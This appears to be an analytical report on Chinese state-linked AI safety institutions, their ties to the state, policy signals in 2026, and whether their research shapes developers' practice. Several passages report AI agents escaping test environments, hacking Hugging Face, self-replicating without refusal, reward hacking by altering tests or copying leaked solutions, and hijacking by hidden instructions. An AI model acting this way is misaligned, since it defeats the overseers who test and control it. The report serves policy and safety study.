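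The division isn't clean, because the same agencies often sign the same documents. In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. AI Plus is also meant to bring agents, among other products, to more than 70% adoption by 2027, so developers have to promote agents while learning to restrain them.

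An institution's position in this system affects whether it hears more from agencies focused on growth or from those focused on control. CAICT answers to the industry ministry, which mainly promotes industrial growth. The CAC, whose main job is control, gave guidance on TC260's governance framework. University research groups have no such parent agency.

### A rating of the ties

The table uses the same evidence for every institution. A tie is close if a state agency can direct the institution's work. It is partial if a government founded or backs the institution but the government's power over the research is unclear. It is loose if the state mainly provides salaries and grants and the researchers choose their own subjects.

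| Institution | Head and Party posts | National tasks | Officials in its leadership | Military or security links | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | President is also deputy Party secretary | Model testing; planned standards for ethics reviews | Leaders work within a ministry body | None known | Close |
| TC260's AI safety group | Chaired by the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | National standards | Vice-chairs from state bodies | One vice-chair comes from a police research institute | Close |
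| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unclear who appoints the director | Calls itself "national-level" | Unclear | None known | Partial |
| BAAI | Unclear who appoints the president | Software for Chinese chips, though no known order | Unclear | US finding of support for the military, which BAAI rejects | Partial |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Led by a professor; unclear who appoints him | None known | Unclear | None known | Partial |
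| CnAISDA | No announced director | Represents China to foreign safety institutes | Unclear | One member serves the military industry | Partial |
| Groups at Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan | Led by professors | Mostly grants | None known | None known for the safety groups | Loose |

The table doesn't record whether an institution has a Party organisation, because nearly every institution of any size should have one. The Party's constitution requires one in any workplace with at least three full Party members. Whether the head also holds a Party post is more informative, and CAICT is the clearest case. Yu Xiaohui signs *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), an essay in the Party's main theory journal, Qiushi, as both CAICT's president and its deputy Party secretary.

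In his essay, Yu supports AI Plus and treats progress in AI as necessary for "winning strategic initiative". He writes that leading Chinese companies can often catch up on a key technology within one or two generations of models. He also discusses the risks that OpenClaw exposed, including unclear permissions, leaks of sensitive information and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. A year earlier, he had warned publicly about AI and weapons of mass destruction. He can raise safety concerns with an audience that few professors reach, but his job also requires him to promote the technology.

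Judging university research groups by formal state control alone would overstate their ties to the national AI drive. The central leadership appoints the presidents of Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan, and by law a Party committee leads every public university. But that authority is far removed from a doctoral student's choice of experiment, and nobody seems to have ordered the Peking group to study elasticity or the Fudan group to test self-replication. A group that took on a task assigned by a national programme would have a closer tie.

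Shanghai AI Laboratory's "partial" rating reflects who can direct the laboratory, not how much it contributes to the national drive, which is probably more than any other institution in the table. Its trillion-parameter science model fits AI Plus closely, and its software for mixed chips helps China depend less on Nvidia. If its governing board turned out to include city or ministry officials, the rating should rise to "close".

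### Defence and security links

BAAI's link to the national AI drive is the most serious on record, but it rests on a single document, the US Entity List notice of March 2025, which BAAI rejects. The notice gives no examples and comes from a government that competes with China in AI, so it is better evidence that the US accused BAAI than that the accusation is true. It does not mention BAAI's safety research.

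The other two links are weaker. CCID, a CnAISDA member, offers testing services to the military industry, but this doesn't show that CnAISDA does. The police institute's seat in TC260's group is evidence that security officials help write AI standards, which is unsurprising given how much *anquan* covers, but it doesn't show that the group works for the police. Similarly, a university's engineering department may have defence contracts that have nothing to do with the university's alignment researchers.

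### Xi's speech in July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on July 17, 2026 (Vaid 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). He called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for officials to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS says Xi had raised loss of control in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds there that safety had usually come at the bottom of leaders' remarks, when they gave it more than a brief mention.

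Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in Qiushi that week, apparently Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), used a wider idea of human control, which Arcesati takes to include preserving people's judgement and power. She therefore doubts that his speech shows concern about alignment as researchers abroad understand it.

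Xi's promises were also mostly about development. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, announced AI application centres with six international groupings, and said China would help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. None of these would fund research on severe risks. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability", which gives ministries little guidance for when the two conflict.

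A week later, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, Qiushi's website published a commentary signed Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). Zhong writes that a long-held fear had finally come true, and explains well how an agent can take hundreds of small steps, each harmless by itself, towards an outcome its designers never imagined. Zhong also blames the United States for leaving AI to the market. That argument became harder to make in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

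### The security minister's essay and the dispute with Anthropic

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on September 13, 2026. It appeared in a magazine called China Netinfo, and a summary carried by the financial site JRJ, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), lists six risks:

1. hostile groups using AI to spread political rumours and threaten the political system
2. more powerful cyberattacks
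3. spying and leaks of secrets
4. foreign monopolies and technology controls that hold back other countries
5. disruption of social governance, including biased algorithms and unclear responsibility
6. changes in warfare

Loss of control isn't among the risks Chen lists. The cyber risk comes closest to frontier safety, since Chen cites Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that attacks are becoming fully automatic. Chen's main concern is people using AI against China, and Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) accordingly led with politics. The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) similarly argues that the more immediate fear for Beijing as a whole is people using AI to tear society apart.

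The essay also shows how quickly the drive is advancing. Chen writes that by June 2026 China had more than 500 million users of AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user a day, far more than anyone reads, so businesses and automated agents must account for most of it. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reports that he linked better AI governance to the national security reforms in the five-year plan.

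On September 14, China's foreign ministry attacked a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development worldwide. Some accounts describe the proposal as American, but it was not US policy, and President Trump had played down such calls the day before, remarking that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei's essay also argued for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Associated Press' *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

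Amodei's offer was a poor test of whether China would ever slow down, because it would have left China permanently behind. The episode does show how easily Chinese officials can treat a safety argument as an attempt to contain China when it comes with export controls.

Confidence in the state's power may be another reason for the reaction. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. That would work only if officials noticed in time and the system was running within their reach. A copy on a foreign server would survive a Chinese blackout, which is one reason the research on self-replication matters to China as well.

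### The November article on human survival

The strongest language came two months later in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an article signed Qing Yuan in Qiushi's November 16 issue. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even create major risks to human survival. CnAISDA had included existential risk in its founding document in 2025, but Qiushi has far more authority with Party officials than an association whose website was only in English.

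Two things limit what the article can show. The passage on survival comes at the end of a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing also proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may build trust, but it postpones cooperation on the problem that Qing describes as potentially fatal.

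In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), published in the People's Daily on December 1, Zhang Hongshi argues that safety capabilities should develop in step with AI technology. His position is close to Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° Law, although he doesn't mention it. He also wants monitoring, audits and a human backstop for high-risk systems. Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences in Guangxi, so his essay is better evidence of what the Party press now finds acceptable than of a decision by the leadership.

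### Whether money or powers followed

There is no sign so far that the new language has led to more funding for safety research. Neither Xi's speech nor the November article announces a safety fund, creates a research body or gives an existing institution the right to test a model before release.

Rule-making has progressed a little more. The guidelines on agents came out before Xi's speech, so the speech can't have caused them. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. TC260 released its third framework in September, but it isn't binding. Chinese standards also let developers choose whether to hire outside safety assessors, according to The Straits Times.

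Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the July speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. If regulators required such tests, they would need skilled testers, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT would be obvious candidates. That would give the institutions real power without a new agency. In DigiChina, Arcesati raised the possibility that the signals would instead tighten regulation without speeding up technical research. By early December, the visible changes were closer to what Arcesati had described, with more guidance and a promise of legislation but no new research programme for severe risks.

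### The case for working inside the state

Singer and colleagues, who studied CnAISDA, see official status as a way for worried scientists to reach decision-makers. They write in AI Frontiers that the truest test of the association's influence will be whether it can move China from discussing frontier risks to reducing them.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gives a reason such access might matter. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he says that Americans fit each new development into a long-running story about artificial general intelligence, while China's political leaders look at new evidence without that story already in mind. If he is right, a convincing test result from a trusted Chinese laboratory could persuade more of those leaders than another warning from California.

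Kyle Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that AI safety must become a domestic priority in China, as climate policy did, and that this doesn't require leaders to believe that superintelligence is near. China long treated climate policy as a foreign demand that might slow its growth, and some commentators called it a Western conspiracy. Then 12 government agencies spent four years studying how a warmer climate would affect China. Their report, published in 2006, found that worsening droughts and other effects were already threatening food security. By 2011, clean technology had become a core part of a five-year plan.

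State-linked institutions are well placed to write a similar study on AI. CAICT could collect evidence from industry, the Shanghai laboratory could run the tests, and Tsinghua's policy scholars could explain the results to officials. Clean energy, however, appealed even to officials who cared little about the climate, because it reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gas and gave it products to export. Research on deceptive models offers no comparable benefit, although protection against automated cyberattacks might. A four-year study would also be badly out of date by the time it appeared.

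### The case against

The sceptics' broadest claim is that China's political system can't support independent safety work. CNAS argues that the party-state "does not tolerate independent power centers" and uses AI for control and competition. On this view, safety researchers can refine the government's policy but not oppose it.

CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have both published unflattering results about Chinese models. State ties evidently don't prevent a researcher from discussing the worst outcomes of AI in public, either. In July 2026, Zeng Yi, the head of the city-backed safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, according to *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026), a Guancha news report.

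The sceptics have a better case on whether these institutions oppose particular national policies. None of them seems to have publicly asked the government to delay the AI Plus targets until agents are safer, though their own tests show how easily agents go wrong. They may have done so privately, as advisers in China often do, but outsiders can't tell whether they did. Even Singer and colleagues, who are more hopeful, conclude that frontier safety comes second to development and economic growth.

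In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire argues that Beijing's AI priorities come mainly from fear of falling further behind. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. As evidence, he writes that the Americans sent technical experts to the two governments' 2024 AI talks to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that Beijing uses safety talks to gain access to technology and recommends much tighter export controls.

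One meeting led by diplomats is weak evidence about laboratories that didn't attend, even though McGuire knows the 2024 talks at first hand. If the problem was who attended, sending researchers from Shanghai or Tsinghua would be an easy way to find out whether they could discuss risks more usefully. His remedy of tighter controls could also weaken the people he would need on the Chinese side, by making it easier for their opponents in Beijing to dismiss safety as a foreign tactic.

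State ties probably help most when safety measures also serve national policy, such as protecting power grids from AI hackers or keeping agents from leaking secrets, and least when safety would require slowing down. The 2027 adoption target is a good test of this, because the government would have to accept a visible delay if it followed a safety institution's advice to slow the spread of agents.

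## Whether their work changes what Chinese AI developers do

Companies build most of China's strongest models, so a state-linked institution can make those models safer only if the companies act on its work. A company might adopt an institution's framework, fix a fault that the institution's test exposed, or bring in the institution's researchers before a release. Outsiders would struggle to see any of this because companies rarely explain why they changed a model, and regulators, customers and foreign competitors often push for the same changes. The best evidence would be a developer publicly crediting an institution's test for a change, but no Chinese developer seems to have done so.

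### What the companies publish

In October 2026, the US research firm SemiAnalysis counted the safety disclosures for models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the study's main figures, which it takes from a Reuters report.

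| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 857 | 100% |
| With a published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

For the other 13 releases, the companies presumably published something about safety that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to a specific model. Of the 31 results, 22 came out after launch. A developer can still fix the model after a late result if it runs on the developer's own servers, but the result may come too late for an open-weight model because people already have copies.

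The count doesn't measure how much testing the companies do, because they may test privately. They almost certainly do some, since a company needs a bank of test questions to register a chatbot, but those questions are mostly about banned content. The count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, so a company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest would score 12.5%. It also starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety tests. A count of flagship models by year would better show whether practice is improving. Still, nine results at launch is an average of one per company in almost six years, which is low however the models are weighted.

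Chinese companies do better on safety where the law sets requirements. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers on safety, no Chinese company made the top three. But the reviewers praised several Chinese practices that domestic regulation requires, and found that binding rules on content labels and incident reports made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. They also gave some credit to voluntary national standards on risk management, which standards bodies write. The law does not appear to require companies to publish the results of severe-risk tests. CAICT could put pressure on companies by naming the models it tests, but it anonymises most of the results.

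### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Outsiders can test a model even if its developer publishes nothing. Concordia AI does this with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began with a report for the third quarter of 2025 on models from 15 developers worldwide. Each model gets a capability score from benchmarks of dangerous skills and a safety score from benchmarks of safeguards. A risk index combines the two, so a capable model with weak safeguards gets a high index. The table shows some results from *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia's summary of that first report.

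| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyBench | Solving hacking puzzles | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 in a year |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80%; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored above 80 |
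| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% of models scored below 50 |

The loss-of-control measurement includes honesty because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Honesty is only a proxy, since an honest model can still take unauthorised actions.

Over the year to autumn 2025, the record risk index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. Each record is the highest value so far, so a single reckless release can raise it permanently, even if every other developer improves.

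The trends for individual companies are more informative about influence. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early and then declined in models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen series, while biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan models. Models were generally getting more capable, so the declines probably came from better safeguards. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework can't explain much of the improvement, because it came out in July 2025, when most of the year was over.

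In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. The finding covers developers worldwide, not only Chinese companies. Commercial and legal incentives would produce this split. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon embarrasses its developer and may break content rules, so the developer has reason to fix it even without research from Shanghai or Peking University. Few customers ask whether a model would deceive its testers, so developers have less commercial reason to work on that problem.

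Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026. It adds harmful manipulation to the four earlier risks and covers more than 80 models from 16 companies, according to a report on Xinhua's website. In August, Concordia said that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Harder tests or a different formula probably account for part of that rise, because the best models already scored 88 out of 100 on WMDP-Cyber in 2025 and couldn't have multiplied their scores on that test. For a fair comparison over time, Concordia would have to score the older models again by the new method. Some increase is still believable, given how quickly models' hacking abilities grew in 2026. If safeguards had kept pace with capability, the indices would have stayed roughly level. Crossing the threshold also doesn't seem to oblige a developer to do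 anything.

### Commitments, departments and internal tests

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the voluntary safety commitments that CAICT and China's AI industry alliance drew up in 2024. These commitments are the most direct link between a state-linked institution and developers' behaviour. Foreign practice probably influenced them, since Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had already signed similar international commitments at the AI summit in Seoul that May.

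Signing is a small change, however. The 2025 revision of the commitments is vaguer about frontier risks, and judging by the SemiAnalysis count, the promises have not made publication at launch normal. A stricter test would compare disclosures before and after each company signed. CAICT has been collecting examples of how companies carry out the commitments, and could make this comparison possible by publishing them by company name.

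Changes inside companies are harder to trace. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for frontier risks but doesn't seem to have published the results. If so, it may have got the idea from the Shanghai laboratory, which had tested DeepSeek's models, or from American developers, which have published such tests for years. Unpublished tests could still lead DeepSeek to change a model, but outsiders can't check the method or tell whether a bad result would delay a release.

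In October 2026, Concordia AI reported on two more changes, a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. Reward hacking means a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by altering the test that checks its code. Reducing it is alignment work, but it also improves the product, because customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its results. DeepSeek would have reason to do it even if no state-linked institution studied alignment.

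ByteDance set up its department three months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Xi called for measures against loss of control. Either event could have persuaded its managers to do so, or they may just have reorganised existing teams, since ByteDance already had a Responsible AI group in 2024.

Concordia also reported in late October that Moonshot was curbing cyber offence in its Kimi models. If a government test prompted this, it was more likely one by the UK AI Security Institute than one by any Chinese institution, because a Kimi model had got around the UK institute's test environment in August.

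### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

The clearest change in how a Chinese company releases a model came on August 14, 2026, when Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. While Zhipu tested and strengthened its safety controls, only selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher said in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

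GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) explains that GLM-5.3 had the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that Zhipu credited the gains to later training. That training included practice at finding vulnerabilities. So Zhipu had chosen to build the ability that made the delay necessary, and an institution with real influence could have raised the issue months earlier.

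Two weeks is also unlikely to be enough for every maintainer to write a fix and every user to install it. Zhipu said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software, many of them serious. The company added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. None of these measures binds someone who downloads the weights, and Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

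Zhipu did not make the delay a general rule either. By August 27 it had released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with its weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). People had already been using that model under another name, so it may have seemed less risky.

State-linked researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities worked with Zhipu and several security companies on the trials that found the flaws, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The article describes the researchers only as helping to find flaws in software. If they also told Zhipu that the model was too dangerous to release immediately, this would be the best example of influence in the field. However, Zhipu began as a spin-off from Tsinghua, so the two have reasons to work together that are unrelated to safety policy.

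Foreign practice is a better explanation. Anthropic had already limited access to its Mythos models because of their hacking ability, and Zhipu's arrangement for security partners was similar. The announcement was also good advertising, since it presented the model to customers as nearly as capable as the American ones.

The prospect of regulation may also have mattered. Five weeks earlier, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought tighter rules might be imminent because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier. A company that wanted to keep publishing its weights had good reason to show that it could do so carefully.

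In October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed tighter export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would ban some exports involving malicious-code generation and restrict some involving vulnerability discovery, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Concordia AI judged that the controls would not end open-weight releases. They could still affect future releases far more than the Shanghai laboratory's framework does, because companies would have to obey an export ban, while they can ignore the framework's yellow zone.

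### Five to ten people per company

Even a company that wants to use the institutions' research needs staff to do it. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies have only five to ten people each working on alignment and harm reduction. They run a Chinese AI safety community, and their students are often employees of these companies, so they have some inside knowledge. But they don't explain how they got the number, and they were looking for donations and partners for a project to address the shortage. The estimate probably leaves out the much larger teams that check for banned content.

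If all nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count had five to ten such staff each, they would have 45 to 90 in total. The rough estimate for Shanghai AI Laboratory alone is 20 to 90. A team of five couldn't keep up with the 57 frontier safety papers that Chinese researchers published in April 2026, let alone repeat the experiments on its company's models.

CMLKevin and Sun say that project leaders want their senior researchers to work on capabilities and see any slowdown as too damaging. As an example of what goes wrong, they describe the practice environments that companies use to train agents. Each has a task and an automatic check, and companies often buy them from outside suppliers. In a set that the phone maker Xiaomi made public, two-thirds had leaks in their Git logs, the records of earlier changes to the code. An agent that finds the solution in such a record gets the reward for copying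 it, so training teaches it to look for shortcuts.

They propose placing people inside the companies to find and repair faulty environments. This would reach developers more directly than another benchmark. The state-linked institutions could do the same, since they have far more researchers who know how to test agents, but the companies would have to give them access to training, which the Shanghai laboratory does not appear to have now.

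Chinese developers can also use foreign research without these institutions' help. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, which checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025, suggests that companies may end up relying on international benchmarks, which have the advantage of being known to foreign customers.

### The best evidence on each side

TC260 has the strongest influence on developers, and its effect is large. Its standards largely determine how companies test chatbots for banned content before launch, so in this case the institution's work is itself a form of regulation. For severe risks, the strongest example is CAICT's commitments, which changed what 17 companies promised but have had little visible effect on what they publish.

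The strongest case for no influence comes from research on self-replication. In December 2024, Fudan researchers reported that an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had copied itself in nine of ten trials and had never refused. They recommended training models to refuse, which would be cheap but not very strong protection. The Shanghai laboratory tested for the same danger in 2025 and again in 2026. Alibaba may have changed its models privately, but it doesn't seem to have responded to the findings, published self-replication tests of its own or announced that it trains its models to refuse.
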